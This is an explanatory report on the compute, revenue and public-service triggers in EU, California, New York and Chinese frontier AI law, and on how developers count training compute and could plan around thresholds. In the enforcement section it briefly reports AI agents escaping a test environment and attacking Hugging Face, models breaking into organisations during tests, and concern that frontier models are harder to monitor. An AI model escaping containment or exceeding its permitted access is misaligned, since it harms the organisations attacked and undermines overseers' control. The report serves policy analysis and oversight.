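# Compute, revenue and public-service triggers in frontier AI law, and the room they leave developers

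## The laws and the points at which their duties begin

Since 2023, the European Union, China, California and New York have each adopted rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that learn from very large collections of text, images or other data and can then write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. Each law covers only some models or companies, and its duties depend on a particular fact, such as the amount of computation used to build a model, the yearly revenue of the company that built it, or the opening of a service to the public. Policy researchers mostly use the word "threshold", but "trigger" is a broader term that also covers facts with no number attached, such as a public launch.

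The same model can meet one trigger and miss another. Imagine a San Francisco company that earned $300 million last year and used 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a large language model. It sells access to the model in Europe and the United States and has never offered a service in mainland China. In the EU, the company faces the full set of duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU AI Act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to a class "with systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the company is a frontier developer because its model took more than 10^26 operations, but it is not a large frontier developer because its revenue does not exceed $500 million. It must publish a short description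 of the model and report grave incidents to the state, but most of the law's other duties do not apply to it. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) do not apply to the company because they cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

The operations in these laws are mostly floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. The two American statutes also count integer operations. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis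 written for legislators, mistakenly gives the threshold of an earlier bill as 10^26 operations per second.

Developers can estimate the figure for a language model with a standard rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the short pieces, often parts of words, that the developer's software cuts the training text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the rest add almost no compute.

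Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth below the EU's line of 10^25. Training the same model on 34 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. Reaching 10^26, the line in California and New York, would require about eleven times the original product of parameters and tokens. The estimate covers only the main training run. Fine-tuning and other later training add to the total, and each law has its own rules for counting them.

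A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is still covered by the AI Act, which has a lower tier for all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally place a model in that tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 as the typical compute for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, which by the formula above means roughly 17 trillion tokens. A 10^24 FLOP model that can only transcribe speech is exempt from the tier, while a model below 10^23 FLOP is included if its abilities are unusually broad.

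### Why lawmakers chose these triggers

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for that mainly because of timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that a developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, before training starts. Test results exist only when the model is finished, and its effects on society only when people have begun to use it. A duty about the handling of training data makes little sense if the developer learns after release that the duty applied. Compute also has fairly settled methods of measurement, and the firms that run data centres could in principle check a developer's figure. The European Commission adds that compute captures both the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, so the law needs only one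 threshold.

The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and Bommasani and colleagues are more critical. As training methods improve, the same ability takes fewer operations to achieve. Part of a model's performance now comes from extra computation when it answers, which training compute does not include. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes compute harder to count. Training compute also does not measure how many people will use a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only criterion, and that if lawmakers use it at all, it probably works best as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

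The EU comes closest to using it that way. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission may designate a model below the line. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a stricter bill for models above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train. He objected that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. SB 53 imposes far lighter duties and requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the definitions need changing, but like SB 1047 it does not cover small models, even dangerous ones.

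Revenue is a rough sign that a company can pay for compliance staff, outside evaluators and lawyers, but it is not evidence of danger. In its SB 53 findings, the legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis that the heavier duties should fall on "better-resourced" developers. The committee also noted there that legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, which suggests that the figure owes a good deal to bargaining.

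Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic measures of company size because they can miss small firms with very capable models (their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and can cover big companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. The second problem hardly arises in California, because the revenue test applies only to a company that has already passed the compute test. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and no frontier model is not covered. The first problem remains, and the legislature partly acknowledged it in a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

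Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced this spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The revenue test can exclude developers that the spending test would have covered, such as a start-up that spends hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training in a year when it sells almost nothing.

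China's Interim Measures apply, with no numerical threshold, when someone uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without doing so. The Measures do not explain this scope, but their stated aims (national security, the public interest, the rights of citizens) and the duties themselves suggest that the reason is users' exposure. Providers are responsible for what the service generates, must protect what users type in, and must keep minors from becoming dependent on it. Whether the rules apply can be known without waiting for user statistics, which is an advantage over thresholds such as the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The drawback is that the basic test ignores capability, so it covers a weak public chatbot but not a very powerful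 model that stays inside the company.

### What each trigger brings with it

The table compares the four laws. For New York, it follows the State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act.

| Law and tier | Trigger | Attaches to | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | As a rule, more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Model | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
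| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Model | All of the above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53, frontier developers | A foundation model above 10^26 operations | Model, and through it the company | Basic transparency report at release; critical safety incidents reported within 15 days; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
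| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Company | All of the above, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments at release, and regular summaries to the state on risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (amended), frontier developers | As in California | Model, and through it the company | Basic transparency report at release; critical safety incidents reported within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
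| New York RAISE Act (amended), large frontier developers | As in California | Company | All of the above, plus California's extra duties for large developers, an ownership disclosure and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | A generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China | Service | Lawful training data; responsibility for content; labels on generated images and video; protection of user data; complaint channels | 15 August 2023 |

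The European Commission gave providers a year, ending on 2 August 2026, before it would enforce the general-purpose rules with fines. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Cooley noted in spring 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override US state AI laws. Both state acts stand unless Congress or the courts decide otherwise.

The duties differ in kind as well as in number, so some thresholds matter more to a developer than others. Above 10^25 FLOP in Europe, a provider must run adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make its model misbehave, and reduce the risks they expose. In California and New York, a large frontier developer's core duty is to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. This is broadly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than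 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this "a very light-touch approach", because the bill sets no particular standard for the framework. The developer must, however, follow the framework it publishes.

The law requires very little of frontier developers below the revenue line. A smaller developer's transparency report must give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, but it need not mention risk. The statute requires summaries of risk assessments only from large frontier developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes them as part of every frontier developer's report. The San Francisco company with $300 million in revenue could therefore meet the reporting duty with a page of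 product information.

China also has a heavier tier of duties, based on a service's influence. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

### Regulatory arbitrage, efficiency, concealment and breach

A developer can plan around a duty that begins at a known threshold. Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging a model, company or release so that a duty does not apply, while the activity and its risk stay much the same. Several other kinds of behaviour produce similar compute or revenue figures.

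Suppose the developer of the earlier model with 50 billion active parameters had planned to train it on 34 trillion tokens, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP. If the team stops at 30 trillion because the last 4 trillion are poor text that teaches the model nothing, that is ordinary efficiency, because it would have stopped there even if Europe had no threshold. If the extra text is useful but the team stops anyway to stay under the threshold, then recovers the lost performance by letting the model calculate longer before each answer, that is arbitrage, because users get much the same model but the presumption of systemic risk no longer applies. Training on all 34 trillion tokens and recording 30 trillion is concealment of the fact on which the trigger depends, and it also breaches the duty to notify the Commission. If the team reports the true figure but skips the required evaluations, it openly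 breaches a duty that clearly applies.

The first three developers look identical from outside because all of them show 9 × 10^24 on paper. Efficiency and arbitrage differ only in the reason for stopping, and only an independent check of the count would expose the concealment. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this second difficulty, citing an earlier AI rule in New York as evidence that very few companies may comply when they alone decide whether a law covers them. A cluster of models just under a threshold would therefore be a reason to look more closely, but not proof of arbitrage.

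The definition of arbitrage also excludes developers that actually give up the risky activity. A company that keeps its chatbot from the Chinese public because it cannot vouch for the content has removed the exposure that the Interim Measures address. Being small is not arbitrage either. The San Francisco company has sold $300 million worth of services and has done nothing to stay below the $500 million threshold. If it grew and moved sales into a separate firm to keep its own revenue down, that would be arbitrage, but it would fail if the company controlled the other firm, because both states add the revenue of affiliates.

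## How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the AI Act defines the systemic-risk class by a model's capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the class, and its provider must show that it does not. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids this presumption, but its model can still enter the class if the European Commission shows that it belongs there. California's SB 53 instead makes 10^26 FLOP part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model just under that figure is outside the law however capable it is.

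### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

Only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class. The Act describes such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, but gives no compute figure for this. The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, so it has a weaker legal status than the 10^25 threshold, which is in the Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

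The Commission took its one-billion-parameter benchmark from recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, and settled on 10^23 only after a public consultation. An earlier list of reference models had included several below that figure. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover, because universities and research non-profits had built them purely for research.

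The type of output matters as well, because the Commission believes language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count as general-purpose, because it produces no language and cannot generate images or video from text. A music generator that sings lyrics produces language, but it does not count either if it only makes music well.

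A provider whose model was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP has only the lower tier's duties on documentation, copyright and training content. A provider from outside the EU also needs a representative there. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties. None of them requires the provider to assess or reduce its model's dangers.

A provider does not need to prepare the documentation or appoint an EU representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the parameters, architecture and usage information public. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly, so a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires customers with very many users to obtain a further licence. A provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website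 and shows paid advertisements there.

According to the European Commission, a provider that releases a systemic-risk model under an open licence must still meet every obligation, including the documentation requirements that the licence would otherwise exempt it from.

### High-impact capabilities and the presumption

A model enters the class under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act leaves the measurement to technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, which the Commission can specify later. In the meantime, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

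The definition is relative, so the bar rises as the best models improve, and the European Commission confirms that the level is not fixed. The compute threshold, however, stays the same until someone changes it. If the leading developers came to use 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would still exceed the threshold, but it might be far less capable than the best models, and the presumption would describe it poorly.

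The same definition creates a legal risk for developers below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission's position is that a model belongs to the class as soon as it meets either condition, and the definition of high-impact capabilities does not mention compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that equals the best in the world therefore seems to satisfy Article 51 as written, before the Commission has decided anything. Its provider would have no duty to give notice, because the Commission ties notice to the facts that create the presumption, which are passing 10^25 FLOP or modifying another company's systemic-risk model with more than about a third of its original training compute. The Commission is more likely to deal with such a model by designating it, since designation gives the provider a clear starting date. But a developer that relies on the compute threshold alone cannot be certain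 that its duties begin only at designation.

### Notice before the model exists

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider knows that it will. Lawmakers reasoned that developers can tell in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, because they reserve computing capacity well before training starts. The Commission therefore expects an estimate of training compute before the main training run begins.

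Take again the model with 50 billion active parameters. If its developer plans to use 34 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks start when the plan makes the crossing reasonably foreseeable. That could be months before there is a finished model to test. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. (In this case the rounded figure would be 1.0 × 10^25, which looks like the line itself.)

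If the developer plans to train on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and no notice is due. The developer must still track the model's total compute, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training after release would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25 and start the two-week notice period. Separate rules determine which operations count toward the total.

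The provider supplies all these figures itself. The civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, such as compute and evaluation results. They made this request in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

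### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model is above the line can argue in its notice that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider supports this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The European Commission strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data and training techniques. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the line, so a provider whose model is at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than the San Francisco company, whose model is at 2 × 10^26.

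A provider may instead concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Safeguards do not count. If a company says that its filters block every dangerous request, the Commission will answer that the model still poses the risk and that the filters are part of how the company should comply. This makes sense, since a company that left the class because of its filters would no longer have to test them.

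The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider contests its classification, and end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. Before rejecting those arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can change its acceptance to a rejection or designate the model on other grounds.

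This procedure gives the developer of a middling model a reason to stay slightly under 10^25 FLOP. A developer that goes slightly over might well win its case, but it has to prepare the evidence and comply while it waits.

### Designation below the line

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act sets out what it must consider. As adopted in 2024, the annex contains seven criteria:

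- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Under the reach criterion, the annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

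The developer that stopped at 30 trillion tokens has changed its position on only two of Annex XIII's seven criteria, data and compute. Its model may do just as well on benchmarks and have just as many customers. A developer that distils a large model into a small one can also reduce the number of parameters, but it doesn't want to reduce sales. Annex XIII therefore covers much of what a compute threshold misses.

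It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a model for popularity alone. Article 51 lets it designate a model for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities, which suggests that a very widely used model could qualify without being as capable as the best models. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The provider of a popular but mediocre chatbot could argue that its model lacks those capabilities and so poses no systemic risk. The Commission would have a stronger case for designating models that reach frontier performance with little compute.

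If the Commission designates a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider's duties start when the Commission informs it, however long the model has been on sale. If a model passed the threshold and the provider failed to give notice, the Commission can designate the model and backdate the duties to the day it crossed. A developer that lawfully stays below the threshold therefore gains at least the time until the Commission acts. After designation, it must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

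The Commission must notice a model before it can designate it. Providers of models below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP do not notify the Commission, and those with open licences need not keep the technical documentation that the AI Office could request. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. This advice is sensible, but an office that follows it will rarely look for models below the threshold unless one performs conspicuously well.

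### What the scientific panel adds

The panel could help with the search. Its work includes model classification, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Until then, the Commission could designate models on its own initiative, but it had no panel to alert it.

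The scientific panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the alert must also identify the provider and give reasons and relevant facts. If a third of its members (20 people) agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse. These powers let outside experts make a reasoned case about a model that its developer never had to report, but Article 51 leaves the decision to the Commission.

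The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission, the agenda covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A model could raise any of these concerns whether it was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 2 × 10^25, so the panel is at least looking at the kind of evidence it would need to support a designation below the 10^25 threshold.

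### Changing the number

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It would do this through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission had not adopted such an act when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, and it treated 10^25 as the current figure.

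A higher threshold would free weaker models from the presumption, so their providers would not have to contest it, but it would also leave more models for the Commission to find by itself. The Commission's power to change the threshold also lets it add benchmarks and other indicators, which could matter more for developers that plan around the compute threshold. If a score on a set of tests also created the presumption, the provider of a very capable model below 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission, which would no longer depend on the panel or on chance to learn of the model.

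### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026). Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published on the weekend of 29 August.

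The requests covered safety and copyright. The safety questions were about model security, testing by independent outside experts, and monitoring once a model is on the market. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

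A model's class already affects what the AI Office asks its provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, so the AI Office can ask a company with a 10^24 FLOP model about copyright. Article 55, which requires risk assessment and incident reporting, covers only systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

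Accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. Mondaq applies "more than 30" to the copyright requests alone. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which cites the Commission directly, gives that figure for copyright and safety requests combined. The second account is probably safer to rely on, but it doesn't specify how many companies received safety questions.

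It is also unknown whether any Chinese developer was among them. Borak places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, which is consistent with the inclusion of Chinese companies but does not establish it. Boursorama notes that the Commission did not publish the recipients' names or countries. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October only that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Act makes no exception for Chinese providers, which face the same presumption as American or French ones if they put a model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market.

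The next known steps concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the EU as "investigating" both companies. Relying on the same report, Constantin adds that the AI Office found the documents the companies first volunteered to be insufficient, but The Next Web, which published her article, had not verified this.

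Virkkunen described an earlier stage to reporters in Lisbon in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the AI Office was still analysing the answers to the first requests and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. She added that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. It is therefore safer to read "investigating" in its ordinary sense than as evidence of a formal procedure.

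According to Uuk's summary of the November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. If the AI Office lacks full information about the two companies it watches most closely, it is unlikely to know much about a developer that never had to notify it.

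Whether the Act covers these incidents at all is also disputed. Constantin reports that some lawyers think it does not cover the tests, because it exempts models used for research and development before they reach the market. That argument does not depend on compute, so it could help a developer even if its model is far above 10^25 FLOP.

If the answers do not satisfy the AI Office, it can evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The open letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to use all these powers. An evaluation could also inform classification by giving the Commission its own measurements of what a model can do. So far, the Commission relies largely on figures supplied by the model's developer, whose legal duties depend on those figures.

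## What counts as training compute under the EU and US state rules

A developer needs to know which operations count before it can compare its model with a compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a language model on text with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. The text training alone is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission counts both stages, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the company must give notice.

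California and New York also count both stages, but their threshold is about nine times 1.1 × 10^25. The EU and the states differ more over indirect contributions to a model, such as text another model generated for it or training done by a different company.

### What the EU adds up

The AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a broad collection of data), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards on selected material) and synthetic data generation (having a model write training material). The European Commission generalizes from these examples that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

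If synthetic data is not public, the provider counts the operations used to generate it, including those for samples it discarded. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Synthetic data that anyone can access adds nothing to the total, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. This exemption is practical, but it means that whether the same data raises the count can depend on whether its maker publishes it.

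The Commission also excludes safety tests, research that only taught the engineers something, and failed experiments in generating data. These exclusions fit the general rule because none of that work goes directly into the model. The exclusion of reward models is harder to explain, because a reward model scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, and those scores shape what the main model learns. If the company in the example used 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a reward model, that compute would still not count toward its total.

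The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP uses a narrower count, which includes only operations that directly update the model's parameters. A small model that used 8 × 10^22 FLOP for these operations and 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private training data would fall below the threshold, even though the broader count would total 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Providers may estimate compute from the model's design, as in the formula 6 × N × D, or from the hardware:

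C = K × L × H × U

Here K is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips reached. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of chip time. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23). The utilisation figure is uncertain, and assuming 40% instead would lower the result by a fifth, to 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

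The Commission accepts any method that the provider honestly believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore stand for a true total as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The provider must document its assumptions and keep tracking actual compute use, so the margin matters most before training ends. Because of this margin, one can infer little from an estimate slightly below the threshold.

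### What California and New York add up

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's count in nearly the same words, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls it cumulative.

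Both acts are stricter on this point than SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that SB 1047 apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 operations. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 without reaching the threshold. Under SB 53, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model.

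The state definitions are much shorter than the Commission's guidelines and leave more open to dispute. They contain no estimation method, no margin of error, and no reference to synthetic data or distillation. A regulator could argue that their list of what counts is not exhaustive, because the count "shall include" the items on it. A developer could answer that computation used to generate data is not used to train the model.

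The table sets the rules side by side. Where the state definitions have no express rule, the entry gives the more natural reading.

| Input | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No express rule, probably outside |
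| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | No express rule, probably outside |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Does not count | No express rule, probably outside |
| Earlier training of parameters that the model inherits | Counts | Probably counts if the developer modifies an existing foundation model; no express rule on merging |
| Safety tests | Do not count | No express rule, probably outside |
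| Further training by another company | That company becomes a provider above about one third of the original compute | Probably counts towards the model's total, but each company's own use still matters |
| Computation at the time of use | Outside the count | Outside the count |

New York may fill some of these gaps by regulation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first review of that state's frontier-model definition, but the department can only recommend changes.

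### When a second company continues the training

Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained. Under the European Commission's approach, such a company takes on a model provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A modification that large should change the model enough that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks.

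The test is relative because training on the same extra data uses more compute on a larger model. An absolute threshold would cover companies that modify large models lightly and miss those that thoroughly retrain small ones.

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second, unconnected company modifies it using another 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The addition equals 37.5% of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold, so the second company becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one also has high-impact capabilities. The second company therefore takes on the systemic-risk duties, although its documentation and copyright duties cover only its own changes.

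If the second company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit replaces the one-third test. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, that is an eighth of the amount that would make the company a provider under the one-third test, so it has a good reason to ask for the original figure.

In California and New York, on a plain reading, the example involves a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report a critical safety incident. The two amounts total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and New York's definition of a frontier model appears to add them, since it includes both the original run and later modifications of "a preceding foundation model" and does not require that one developer do both. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends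 to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The first company has used 8 × 10^25 operations and the second 3 × 10^25, so neither meets it alone.

CounselStack's copy of the California statute has the same wording about the developer's own use, so it raises the same difficulty. A regulator could reply that the developer test refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run. That reading would serve the law's purpose better, but it fits poorly with the words "the person has used", because the second company benefited from the first company's 8 × 10^25 operations but did not use them.

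New York's rules deal better with companies that worked together, because the New York State Senate's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that agreed to divide one training project could therefore count as a single developer with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A company that downloads an unrelated developer's open model and keeps training it would not fit that description.

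SB 1047 had a separate test for a second company that fine-tuned an existing model. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Even this test would not have applied to the example, because the starting model was below 10^26 operations and so was not a covered model.

The EU's one-third test also leaves a smaller gap. In the earlier example, a model had 9 × 10^24 FLOP of text training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If a different company does the reinforcement learning, it adds only 22% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. The first company counts only work that it did or commissioned. Neither company therefore has to notify the Commission about the finished model, which took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although a single company doing both stages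 would.

If the second company instead added 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 44% of the original compute, it would become the provider. The Commission's rule on inherited parameters would then seem to add the original 9 × 10^24 to that company's count, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. The gap is therefore narrow. It exists only when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the combined total can never exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. The Commission could also depart from the one-third figure, which it calls indicative, and it can designate a model that the count misses.

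### How much ability fine-tuning adds

Whether gaps like these matter depends on how much capability a developer can get for each operation the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated this for several techniques, mostly from experiments published between 2018 and 2024. They warn that the experiments "were not explicitly designed to measure" compute savings. Their paper predates the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, so its figures are more useful today than its account of the law.

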